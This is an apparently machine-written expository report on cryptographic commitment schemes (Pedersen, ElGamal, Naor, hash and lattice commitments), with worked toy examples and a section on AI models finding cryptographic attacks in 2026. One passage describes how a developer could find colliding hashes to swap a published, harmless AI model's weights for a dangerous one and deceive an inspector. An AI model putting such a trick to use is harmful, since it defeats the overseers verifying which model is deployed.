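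The method yields a long list of candidate schemes that are all binding, but perhaps only one is hiding, and nobody knows which. A standard solution is to split the value into random pieces that add up to it and commit to each piece with a different candidate. One hiding candidate is enough to conceal the value, and the committer cannot change any piece because every candidate is binding.

Relying on such a weak assumption makes a scheme less efficient. Pedersen's committer sends one message, using less than two multiplications per bit of the value, while a scheme that uses a one-way function only as a subroutine needs at least the minimum number of rounds described earlier. Haitner and colleagues call their own construction "rather involved", though they mention that a much simpler one followed. Their construction is also only statistically hiding, while Pedersen's is perfectly hiding.

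## How does a perfectly binding commitment work, and who could read it?

Marta's Pedersen commitment, the single number 6, fits all eleven prices on her list, so she could reopen it to any of them if she ever learned the logarithm of h. Sending one more number removes that freedom. In an ElGamal commitment, which has the same form as a message in the ElGamal encryption scheme, the committer draws a random r and sends the pair

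(gʳ, gᵐ · hʳ)

In the small group used before, with g = 4 and h = 9, Marta's price is number 3 and her random number is 5. Since 4⁵ leaves remainder 12 after division by 23, she sends (12, 6). The 6 still fits eleven combinations of price and random number, but each combination now needs a different first number:

| Value m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
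| r that fits the 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| First number, 4ʳ | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |

Only r = 5 gives 12, and with r = 5 only the value 3 gives 6. The buyer now rejects the opening (7, 10), which passed as a second opening of the Pedersen commitment, because 4¹⁰ gives 6 instead of 12.

### Binding holds whoever chose h

The same reasoning works in any group of prime order q. Each element is a power of g for exactly one exponent modulo q, so the first number determines r. Dividing the second number by hʳ leaves gᵐ, which determines m. This argument doesn't assume that anything is hard to compute, so even a committer with unlimited computing power can't equivocate. It also doesn't depend on how h was chosen, so Marta has only one opening even if she knows the logarithm of h.

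The buyer must check that g and h belong to the group. If Marta supplied h = 0, her second number would be 0 for every price. If she supplied g = 22, which is −1 modulo 23, then g³ and g⁷ would be equal, and she could open a commitment to 8,000 euros as one to 12,000. The buyer can detect both by raising each parameter to the power 11 modulo 23, since a member of the group gives 1, while 0 gives 0 and 22 gives 22. The buyer must also refuse g = 1, which passes this test but makes every gᵐ equal to 1.

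As with Pedersen commitments, multiplying two ElGamal commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A commitment to 4 with random number 3 is (18, 2). Multiplying each number by the matching number in Marta's pair gives (9, 12), a commitment to 7 with random number 8.

### What hiding now depends on

The buyer's system holds g, h and the pair gʳ, gᵐhʳ. The price m is safe as long as the receiver can't tell the mask hʳ from a random group element. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no one with limited computing power, given g, h and gʳ, can do this noticeably better than by guessing. If the mask were random, the second number would be equally likely to be any group element, whatever the price, so the pair would contain no information about m. A receiver who could guess the price from the real pair could therefore tell the real mask from a random one, which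 DDH rules out. Conversely, a receiver who could solve the DDH problem could divide the second number by gᵐ for each price m on the list and see which quotient was the mask.

Silde's 2025 university lecture *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* gives the hardness of discrete logarithms as the condition for hiding. That condition is necessary but not always enough. Suppose Marta used all 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23 instead of the group of 11, with g = 5 and h = 7. Her commitment to 3 with r = 5 would be (20, 9). For a prime modulus, the Jacobi symbol from Blum's coin toss shows whether a number is a square modulo that prime. Neither 5 nor 7 is a square, so their powers are squares only when the exponent is even. The first number, 20, is the remainder of 5ʳ. It is not a square, so r is odd and 7ʳ is not a square either. The second number, 9, is the remainder of 5ᵐ × 7ʳ. It is a square, so 5ᵐ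 cannot be a square and m is odd. The system has ruled out the six even-numbered prices without finding a logarithm, and the same method works with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The group of 11 contains only squares, so this test reveals nothing there. Prime order doesn't guarantee that the DDH problem is hard, though. In some elliptic-curve groups of prime order, discrete logarithms seem hard, but an extra operation called a pairing solves DDH. It is safer to require a group in which DDH is hard, as alinush does in *ElGamal encryption*.

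### Whoever knows the logarithm of h can read everything

Since h = 4⁸, the exponent 8 is a trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can read Marta's commitment. The holder raises her first number, 12, to the 8th power, which gives 8 modulo 23. This equals her mask, 9⁵. Dividing 6 by 8 modulo 23 gives 18, which is 4³, so her price is number 3. The holder has to recognize 18 as the third power of 4, which is easy for a price list but impractical if m is a random 256-bit number. *Commiments Schemes*, an exercise sheet from the École normale supérieure in Paris, avoids this by committing to a group element M directly, as (gʳ, M · hʳ). The holder can then recover M without having to find an exponent.

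Nobody can open an ElGamal commitment to a different value, but anyone who knows the logarithm of h can read every committed value. In Pedersen's scheme, the same logarithm lets its holder open a commitment to a different value but reveals nothing about the original. If the buyer's system generated h, it could have kept the exponent, and Marta would have no way of noticing.

The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* point out that any secure public-key cryptosystem gives a commitment scheme. Someone generates a key pair, publishes the public key and deletes the secret one, and the committer encrypts her value. If decryption is always correct, a ciphertext can't stand for two values, so binding is perfect. The weak point is that nobody can verify the deletion. The slides add that ElGamal doesn't need this step, because anyone can make the public key without knowing the secret one. A public hash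 function can generate the public key, as it can Pedersen's parameters, and Silde suggests feeding it digits of π or lottery numbers.

An even simpler option is for Marta to choose h herself. She already knows her price, and knowing the logarithm of h doesn't help her change it, so she only has to keep the logarithm from the buyer. With a Pedersen commitment, the buyer could safely choose h and keep its logarithm from Marta, because knowing it wouldn't help the buyer learn the price.

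### A one-way permutation and one hidden bit

ElGamal commitments need a group with a special structure. In Blum's other coin toss, Alice sends f(x) and Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. This needs only a one-to-one function that hides the answer, but a function can be hard to invert and still reveal it. For example, f(x) = 5ˣ modulo 23 maps the numbers from 1 to 22 one-to-one onto themselves, and in large versions nobody knows how to recover x efficiently. Yet f(x) is a square exactly when x is even, so Bob would win every toss. Such leaks are partly why Blum preferred his other design to this one.

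Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, showed that a scheme does not need a leak-free function. A hard-core bit of f is easy to compute from x, but nobody can guess it from f(x) much better than by tossing a coin. Blum and Micali had found one for functions like 5ˣ in 1982. That year Yao also showed how to turn any one-way permutation into a new one with a hard-core bit, by cutting the input into many short pieces and applying f to each. Goldreich and Levin object that the pieces become too short to be safe. As they describe Yao's construction, an input of 65,536 bits splits into 4,096 pieces of 16 bits, and a computer can try all 65,536 values of each piece almost instantly.

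Their own hard-core bit uses a second random string p, as long as x, which the committer sends in the clear. The bit is 1 if x and p both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1011 and p = 0110 they share a single 1, in the third position, so the bit is 1. A committer who wants to fix a bit b then proceeds as follows:

1. She picks x and p at random and computes their shared bit.
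2. She sends f(x), p, and b combined with the shared bit: b itself if the shared bit is 0, and the opposite of b if it is 1.
3. To open, she reveals x, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

Rotem (2023) proves that this kind of scheme is binding in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*. Because f is one-to-one, each f(x) comes from only one x. That x determines the shared bit, which determines b. If f sent two inputs to the same output, the committer could look for such a pair whose shared bits differ and open the commitment to either value of b.

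Hiding is harder to prove because the proof can assume only that f is hard to invert. If a program could always compute the shared bit from f(x) and p, running it on p = 1000 would give the first bit of x, p = 0100 would give the second, and so on until all of x was known. If the program is right for only 90% of the strings p for this x, one can run it on a random p and on the same p with its first bit flipped. Both answers are right at least 80% of the time, and when they are, they differ exactly if the first bit of x is 1. A majority vote over many random choices of p then gives that bit with high probability.

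This method fails for a program that is right 51% of the time, and handling that case is Goldreich and Levin's main achievement. Their algorithm builds candidates for x one bit at a time and drops those that agree too poorly with the program's answers. They prove that only a few candidates can remain after each round. At the end, computing f on each remaining candidate shows which one is x. So anyone who can guess the bit even slightly better than chance can invert f, with only a polynomial loss of efficiency.

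*Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver* calls the resulting scheme "folklore" and states that it uses the permutation once per committed bit. Goldreich and Levin also show that one use can hide several bits, up to a number proportional to the logarithm of the work needed to invert f.

### Naor's scheme

Nobody knows how to make a one-way permutation out of an arbitrary one-way function. *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness* (Naor, 1991) avoids the need for one by having the receiver send the first message. Its scheme uses a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string that no one with limited computing power can tell from a truly random one. Any one-way function is enough to build such a generator.

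1. The receiver picks a random string R of 3n bits and sends it.
2. The committer picks a random n-bit seed s and computes G(s), which is also 3n bits long. To commit to 0 she sends G(s). To commit to 1 she sends G(s) ⊕ R, which is G(s) with a bit flipped wherever R has a 1.
3. To open, she reveals the bit and s, and the receiver recomputes the string.

To equivocate, she needs two seeds, s and t, for which G(s) = G(t) ⊕ R, or equivalently G(s) ⊕ G(t) = R. There are 2ⁿ choices for each seed, so G(s) ⊕ G(t) can take at most 2²ⁿ values. The receiver chose R at random from 2³ⁿ strings, so the chance that R is one of those values is at most 2²ⁿ/2³ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ.

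A tiny case with n = 2 shows the counting. Let G send the four seeds to these strings:

| Seed | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(seed) | 010011 | 101110 | 110101 | 011000 |

The six pairs of different seeds give six different combined strings, and combining a string with itself gives 000000. So 7 of the 64 possible strings R let the committer cheat, about 11%, which is below the bound of 25%. One of them is 111101. If the receiver sends it, the committer can reply with 010011 and open that to 0 with seed 00 or to 1 with seed 01. For the other 57 strings, such as 111100, no cheating reply exists, even for a committer with unlimited computing power.

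The counting argument depends only on G's input and output lengths, so binding holds even if G is a bad generator. Only hiding depends on G's quality. A safe R also keeps every later commitment made with it binding, because whether the committer can cheat depends on R, not on the reply. Hiding holds for any R, even one the receiver chose maliciously, because flipping a fixed set of bits in a random-looking G(s) leaves it looking random.

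The drawback is length. With 128-bit seeds, each committed bit takes 384 bits. Marta needs four bits to encode a price number from 0 to 10, so she would send 192 bytes, compared with about 64 for an ElGamal commitment in a compact group of about 2²⁵⁶ members.

### Reading a commitment by force

An unbounded receiver doesn't need a trapdoor for any of these schemes. It reads the value as soon as the commitment arrives:

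- **ElGamal:** it finds the r for which gʳ is the first number, and divides the mask out of the second.
- **One-way permutation:** it tries every x until f(x) matches, then computes the shared bit.
- **Naor:** it tries every seed until G(s) equals the string it received, with or without R.

In the van sale, this would give the buyer's system back the advantage of going second. The system would bid 8,000, Marta would open her commitment, every check would pass, and the sale would look fair.

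She would also have no evidence to take to court. Forging a Pedersen opening produces a message she could use, but reading an ElGamal commitment happens entirely on the reader's own machine. A bid equal to her minimum might be luck or a good knowledge of used vans. If the company bought fifty vans and matched the seller's minimum every time, sellers who compared their bids and minimums would have reason to suspect it, but a careful system would avoid this pattern by bidding a little over the minimum.

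### Storing a commitment for later

A receiver with ordinary computers can't read the commitment today, but it can store it and may be able to read it later. A billion ElGamal commitments of 64 bytes each fit in 64 gigabytes. Suppose the system had bid 7,000 euros and Marta had turned it down without opening her commitment. The company could keep her pair and read it once someone found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could compute them quickly with Shor's 1994 algorithm. The discrete logarithm of h alone would be enough to read every commitment made with the same parameters.

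How long the assumption must hold therefore depends on which guarantee relies on it. If binding is computational, the assumption normally has to hold only until the opening, as in Pedersen's scheme. Blum's five-year limit on lawsuits covered the period after the opening, and he notes that the limit becomes unnecessary if Alice signs her opening.

If hiding is computational, the assumption behind it has to hold for as long as the secret matters, and no later message has the effect of Alice's signature. Marta can't take back the string or strengthen it. If she moves to a larger group next year, that protects her next commitment, but the buyer still has the old one. This hardly matters for a price that she opens ten minutes later, but it may matter for the rest of her life if she never opens the commitment.

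She can hedge before sending anything by again splitting her price number into random parts. She commits to one part with ElGamal and to the other, bit by bit, with Naor's scheme, so anyone trying to read the price has to break both DDH and the generator. The two assumptions should be as unrelated as possible, because if the generator also relied on discrete logarithms, anyone who could compute them could read both parts.

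## Which property is unconditional in hash and lattice commitments?

Pedersen's formula always hides perfectly and ElGamal's always binds perfectly. The simplest commitment in everyday use has no fixed side. The committer hashes her value m together with a random string r and sends

c = H(m, r)

Which guarantee is unconditional in a hash commitment depends on the lengths of r and the hash. A hash that shortens its input has collisions, and an unbounded committer would find them. Binding is then only computational, although people often assume it is unconditional because nobody has ever shown two inputs with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. If r is short compared with the hash, however, there may be no second opening to find.

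### Counting the openings

Suppose the value is a single bit, r has k bits and the hash has n bits. Treat H as a random function, meaning that each input gets an independent, uniformly random output. There are 2ᵏ ways to commit to 0 and 2ᵏ ways to commit to 1, so there are 2²ᵏ pairs with one of each. Each pair shares a hash with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average 2²ᵏ⁻ⁿ pairs open the same commitment to both 0 and 1.

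An honest committer cannot choose among all these pairs, because she has already drawn one r and sent one c. Each of the 2ᵏ candidate openings to the other bit matches c with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ of them match.

| k | n | Pairs that open both ways | Openings of an honest commitment to the other bit | Unconditional guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹⁹² | binding |
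| 128 | 256 | 1 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | none |
| 256 | 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 1 | none |
| 512 | 256 | 2⁷⁶⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | hiding |
| 128 | 384 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | binding |

With k = 64, the chance that any ambiguous pair exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Without such a pair, the committer cannot equivocate, however much it computes. Hiding is weak, though, because the machine imagined earlier, which tests 10¹⁸ candidates a second, could try every r for both bits in 37 seconds.

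With k = 128, a typical choice, there is one ambiguous pair on average, and the chance that at least one exists is about 63%. An honest committer will almost certainly never produce one. An unbounded cheating committer would search for one and, if one exists, send the corresponding string every time.

With k = 256, neither guarantee is unconditional. A cheating committer has 2²⁵⁶ pairs to choose from. An unbounded receiver can count the openings to each bit and guess the bit with more, because the true bit has at least one and the other may have none. This guess would be right about 76% of the time.

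With k = 512, every string has about 2²⁵⁶ openings to each bit. The two counts differ by only about one part in 2¹²⁸, so an unbounded receiver's advantage in guessing the bit is smaller than 2⁻¹²⁸. Binding now depends on how hard it is for the committer to find two openings of the same string to different bits. She can hash about 2¹²⁸ openings to each bit and look for a match, which would take the same machine around twenty trillion years.

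A longer hash fixes the binding of the k = 128 scheme. With n = 384, the probability that an ambiguous pair exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, and a receiver with ordinary computers still has 2¹²⁸ random strings to search. Naor's scheme needs 384 bits for a 128-bit seed for the same reason.

Marta's eleven prices form 55 pairs of values, which raises the chance of an ambiguous commitment from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 2⁻¹²². Longer values need a longer hash. For a 256-bit value with a 128-bit r, the same margin requires about 900 bits.

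### Real hash functions carry no such proof

The count applies to random functions, but SHA-256 is one fixed function. It either has an ambiguous pair at a given k or it doesn't, and at k = 128 nobody could check every input to find out. The count only describes what to expect if the function has no special structure, and the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 turned out to have some. Wang Xiaoyun and colleagues published collisions for MD5, once a standard choice, in 2004. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash after about 2⁶³ computations, while a generic search needs about 2⁸⁰.

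Hiding needs an assumption beyond collision resistance. Let H′(m, r) be the bit m followed by H(m, r). Any collision in H′ is also a collision in H, so H′ is at least as binding, but its first bit reveals m. *Code-based Signatures from New Proofs of Knowledge for the Syndrome Decoding Problem* (2022) bases binding on the difficulty of finding collisions, but hiding on treating the hash as a random function.

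A slightly longer scheme avoids that second assumption. Collision-resistant hash functions are enough for statistically hiding commitments, as Wee (2007) notes in *One-Way Permutations, Interactive Hashing and Statistically Hiding Commitments*. One construction reuses Goldreich and Levin's shared bit. The committer picks two random 512-bit strings, x and p, and sends H(x), p, and her bit b combined with the shared bit of x and p.

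This scheme replaces the one-way permutation in the earlier scheme with a shrinking hash, which reverses the guarantees. A 256-bit hash leaves about 2²⁵⁶ candidates for x. For almost every p, those candidates split almost evenly between the two values of the shared bit, so even an unbounded receiver gains an advantage of less than 2⁻¹²⁸. This bound holds for any function with a 256-bit output, however badly designed. To equivocate, the committer needs a second x with the same hash, which is a collision.

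The usual definition of binding, which requires only that the committer cannot produce two openings, can be too weak against a quantum committer. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* cites a 2014 result showing this when all parties can query a specially designed black-box function. There, a scheme can satisfy the definition while a quantum committer still chooses which value to open after sending the commitment. She can produce either opening, but never both. This is impossible if the commitment has only one opening.

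### A paper title recovered by guessing

If k is 0, the committer hashes the value alone. On Sunday 29 November 2026, rumors were circulating that Anthropic had found a weakness in some widely used cryptography. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed on the result, posted a hash of the forthcoming paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to a timeline in the newsletter thezvi, the title was recovered at 7:10 the next morning.

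Michael DeBono, a security researcher, had found it with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", as Aaronson puts it. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that its own calculation of the SHA3-256 hash of DeBono's title matched the posted one. (The Block credits the hash to another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi.)

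The title could be recovered by guessing, without breaking SHA3-256. Finding an input for a random 256-bit output would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but the title was a sixteen-word phrase in the standard vocabulary of lattice cryptography, and anyone could check a guess immediately by hashing it. If a good language model could narrow each word, given the words before it, to six candidates, there would be 6¹⁶ possible titles, or about 2.8 trillion. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second would finish in 47 minutes.

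Hashing the title together with a random 128-bit string would have multiplied the work of guessing the title by 2¹²⁸. Even with the right title on his list, DeBono would have had no way to tell. Hoskinson would only have had to keep the string and publish it with the title. He would have needed a new string for each title, because revealing a reused string would have exposed the other commitment to guessing.

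Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA3-256 hash, so the commitment was binding and Hoskinson could not have switched to another title. But the hash did almost nothing to keep the title secret.

### Lattice commitments

The paper describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is far from practical at the sizes in use. Another family of commitments is based on such problems and is designed to resist quantum computers that could compute discrete logarithms. These schemes use only multiplication, addition and remainders, and they require the committer's random numbers to be small.

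A toy version works modulo 101 with the public numbers 50, 10 and 26. To commit to a bit m, the committer picks r and s, each −1, 0 or 1, and sends the remainder of

50m + 10r + 26s

For m = 0, r = 1 and s = −1, the sum is −16, which is 85 modulo 101. The receiver recomputes the sum and also checks that r and s are small. Without that check, the committer could open 85 to the bit 1 with r = 54 and s = 0, since 50 + 540 = 590 leaves remainder 85. Such an equation is easy to solve if r and s can be any size.

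Suppose that one commitment had small openings to both bits. Subtracting one opening from the other would give 50 as 10d + 26e, where d and e are differences between small numbers and so lie between −2 and 2. None of the 25 such combinations leaves remainder 50, so the toy scheme is perfectly binding. If the first public number were 16 instead, binding would fail, because 16 = −10 + 26. The string 16 would then open to 1 with r = s = 0, and to 0 with r = −1 and s = 1.

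Replacing the two small random numbers with ten, each with its own random public multiplier, changes the unconditional property from binding to hiding. The committer then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 random choices but only 101 possible strings to send, so each string has about 585 openings to each bit. On average over the multipliers, an unbounded receiver guesses the bit correctly at most 52% of the time. The committer can open a string to either bit, but only because the example is small enough to search.

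Real schemes replace the toy's single sum with many sums at once, usually with much larger moduli. *Secure Two-Party Matrix Multiplication from Lattices and Its Application to Encrypted Control* (2026), a paper on computing with private data, gives the general form as h = Aμ + Br, where μ is the value, r is a list of small random numbers, and A and B are tables of public random numbers. Two assumptions can protect such a commitment:

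- **Short integer solution (SIS):** nobody can efficiently find small numbers, not all zero, that make every sum in a random table come out as 0. Subtracting two openings would give such numbers, so SIS protects binding.
- **Learning with errors (LWE):** nobody with limited computing power can tell sums like Br, with a suitable number of small random entries, from random numbers. LWE therefore protects hiding, since Br masks the value.

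The counting from the toy example carries over. Suppose a commitment is n numbers modulo q and uses t random numbers from −1, 0 and 1. There are qⁿ possible commitments and 5ᵗ possible differences between two choices of the random numbers. If 5ᵗ is far below qⁿ, a second opening to another value almost certainly does not exist, so only hiding needs a computational assumption. If 3ᵗ is far above qⁿ, every commitment matches every value for about the same number of random choices, so only binding needs one. Between these ranges, both guarantees are computational. *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026) uses a commitment of this kind, whose hiding relies on LWE and whose binding relies on SIS.

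The best-known design is by Baum and colleagues. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Computations with CRISP* (2020) describes a version in which two settings, n and k, fix the shape of the public tables, and polynomials replace single numbers so that the tables take less space. With n = 1, a value that is one polynomial, a modulus near 2³², and k random polynomials with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the commitment consists of two polynomials, which together hold 64 bits for each coefficient position.

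Each random polynomial contributes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per position. From k = 41 on, the randomness exceeds the 64 bits, and hiding can be unconditional. For binding, the first polynomial of the commitment must determine the randomness by itself. It holds 32 bits per position, and each random polynomial adds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of possible differences, so binding can be unconditional up to k = 13. From 14 to 40, both properties are computational. These thresholds are rough, because a full proof has to account for the structure of the polynomials, and choosing secure parameters takes further analysis. Designers often prefer the middle range because it avoids the extra length that either unconditional guarantee requires.

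The public key can also determine which property is unconditional, as in Damgård and Nielsen's scheme with two kinds of key. *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) proposes a lattice version based on Regev's encryption scheme. An ordinary public key from Regev's scheme makes the commitment unconditionally binding, and a table of uniformly random numbers serves as the hiding key. Under the LWE assumption, a computationally bounded party cannot tell the two kinds of key apart.

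All of this assumes that the scheme built on the hard problem is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published designs and found a commitment based on a relative of LWE that opens to every message with probability one. They stress that the failures they found are in the constructions, not in the underlying hardness assumptions.

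### Perfect binding needs a long commitment

A hash commitment can be much shorter than the value, but no choice of lengths makes such a short commitment perfectly binding. Perfect binding requires that no two of the 2ᵐ possible m-bit values share a commitment string, and only 2ᵐ − 1 strings, counting the empty one, are shorter than m bits. So at least one value needs a commitment of m bits or more. Letting the receiver speak first does not help, because the same count applies after each message he might send.

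Hiding makes the commitment longer. If a given value has only S possible commitments, a receiver who suspects that value can keep making fresh commitments to it and will match the committer's string after S attempts on average. For this to take 2¹²⁸ attempts, every value needs 2¹²⁸ strings of its own, so a commitment to an m-bit value must have at least m + 128 bits.

This adds only a few bytes for Marta's price, but it matters a great deal for the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that determine its behavior. Suppose a developer wants to commit to the model it has trained, so that it can later prove to an inspector that it hasn't swapped it. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The developer publishes the model's 32-byte SHA-256 hash. On average, 2^(16 trillion − 256) files of that size share each possible hash.

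Most of those files are noise, but enough are working models that a developer could search for two with the same hash. Changing the last bit of a weight usually makes almost no difference to a model's behavior. By varying 128 such bits in a harmless model and 128 in a dangerous one, the developer gets 2¹²⁸ versions of each and can expect about one matching pair. An unbounded developer would find it at once. Any other developer would need the twenty-trillion-year search, unless SHA-256 has a weakness like those of its predecessors. Replacing an honest model after publishing its hash is harder, because the developer needs a file that matches that particular hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

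A perfectly binding commitment to the same weights would take at least 2 terabytes and would amount to an encrypted copy of the whole model. The inspector would have to store it, and the developer would have to trust that nobody would decrypt it later. The 32-byte hash cannot leak the model in this way, because it carries at most 256 bits of information about the weights, however powerful the inspector's computer is. But anyone who obtains a leaked file can use the hash to confirm that it is the real model. Hashing a random string along with the weights prevents this, as long as the developer keeps the string secret.

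## Is a very capable AI an unbounded adversary?

An AI system is not an unbounded party. The twenty-trillion-year search needed to break a 256-bit hash by brute force would take it as long as anyone else with the same hardware. Physics limits how much searching anyone can do, but an attacker who finds a better method can skip most of the search, and no known law limits how good that method can be.

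### What a search costs in energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Even the best Bitcoin-mining machines, which only compute hashes, use roughly 15 trillionths of a joule per hash, about five billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. The last column below assumes a one-gigawatt data center containing only such chips.

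| Steps | Minimum energy, one bit erased per step | Energy on mining chips | Time at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.05 J | 2.8 × 10⁸ J | 0.3 seconds |
| 2⁸⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁵ J | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ J | 1 week |
| 2¹²⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ J | 5.1 × 10²⁷ J | 160 billion years |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ J | 1.7 × 10⁶⁶ J | 5.5 × 10⁴⁹ years |

A search of 2¹²⁸ steps on mining chips would use enough energy to boil away the oceans, a comparison also made in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026). Physics alone does not rule out a search of that size, because the minimum energy in the second column is about 270 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the electricity the world uses in a year. But even chips a million times more efficient than today's would need 160,000 years at one gigawatt.

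A search of 2²⁵⁶ steps is out of reach for any chip that erases bits. Even at the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy under Landauer's limit equals what 17 million stars like the Sun would release if all their mass turned into energy. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that does useful work on this scale.

Quantum computers give only a limited speedup for searching. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, so finding a 128-bit random number would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. These steps must run one after another, which would take 585,000 years at a million steps a second. Using a hundred machines makes the search only ten times faster. Doubling the random number's length to 256 bits brings the search back to about 2¹²⁸ steps, the same as a classical search for a 128-bit number.

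### How a better method changes the count

The group of 11 used earlier shows how much work a better method can save. Finding the logarithm of 9 to base 4 by trial takes eight steps. To shorten the search, the attacker writes the exponent as 4a + b, with b between 0 and 3, and lists 4⁰, 4¹, 4² and 4³, which are 1, 4, 16 and 18. The attacker then divides 9 repeatedly by 4⁴, which is 3, until the result is on the list. The first division gives 3 and the second gives 1, which is 4⁰, so a is 2, b is 0, and the exponent is 8.

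A discrete logarithm in a group of q elements can be found in about √q steps instead of q, so a group of 2²⁵⁶ elements offers only 128 bits of security. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no method is substantially faster if it only multiplies and compares elements. A faster method has to exploit how the elements are represented.

Such methods exist for remainders modulo a prime, so those groups need numbers thousands of bits long. For elliptic-curve groups, whose members are points on a curve, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists no comparable general method for ordinary computers. Designers therefore accept curves of only 256 bits. The two common ones are P-256, a US government standard, and Curve25519.

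Confidence in such choices rests on decades of failed attempts, and AI systems have begun to overturn beliefs of this kind. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Satisfiability is the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds, and the hypothesis states that the work of solving it must grow exponentially with n. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) includes an interview with three computer scientists, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, who are helping to organize an independent review.

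Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that Ryan Williams, one of the three, asked OpenAI whether the result affected encryption. The company replied that it had checked and was reasonably confident that the result broke nothing. Later that month, researchers in Bochum used the result to build a faster algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

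For a curve over b-bit numbers, the Bochum algorithm takes 2^(C·b/(log₂ b)^¼) steps, where C is a constant that nobody has published. The generic method takes 2^(b/2) steps, so the new algorithm is faster only if (log₂ b)^¼ exceeds 2C. If C is 1, the curve must be longer than 65,536 bits. If C is 2, it must be longer than 2²⁵⁶ bits, which is too long to write down. The preprint, which no one has yet reviewed, therefore refutes a general belief about curves but doesn't give an attack on P-256.

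The claimed refutation does not threaten hashes for now either. An attacker can translate the search for a SHA-256 collision into a satisfiability problem with roughly one variable per logic gate, or more than 100,000 variables. A method that took only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would still need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Tamindir describes both companies' algorithms as purely theoretical and adds that, according to Anthropic's paper, the result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice.

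### What Claude Mythos Preview found in July 2026

The HAWK attack mentioned at the start of this report came from a one-week project. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST for signatures that resist quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid rotated. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would speed up an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

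Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic published code that recovers a key, and The Hacker News (2026) gives its expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition.

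The other July result concerns AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES-128 encrypts each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster by removing a step that required 256 guesses. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, which is more than a billion times all the data the world stores. It does not work on the full ten rounds, so a Naor commitment whose generator uses AES is as safe as before.

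Outsiders can test the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack, so checking it means reading the argument. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model produced in a week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also describes the two findings as very different in quality.

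Anthropic also lists smaller gains, including a less than tenfold improvement in attacks on the old hash function SHA-1. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark Anthropic built with three universities, models also found an apparently unknown error in the published security proof of the encryption scheme KINDI.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

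Four months later Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, written with an unreleased research version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The other three support the security of lattice schemes.

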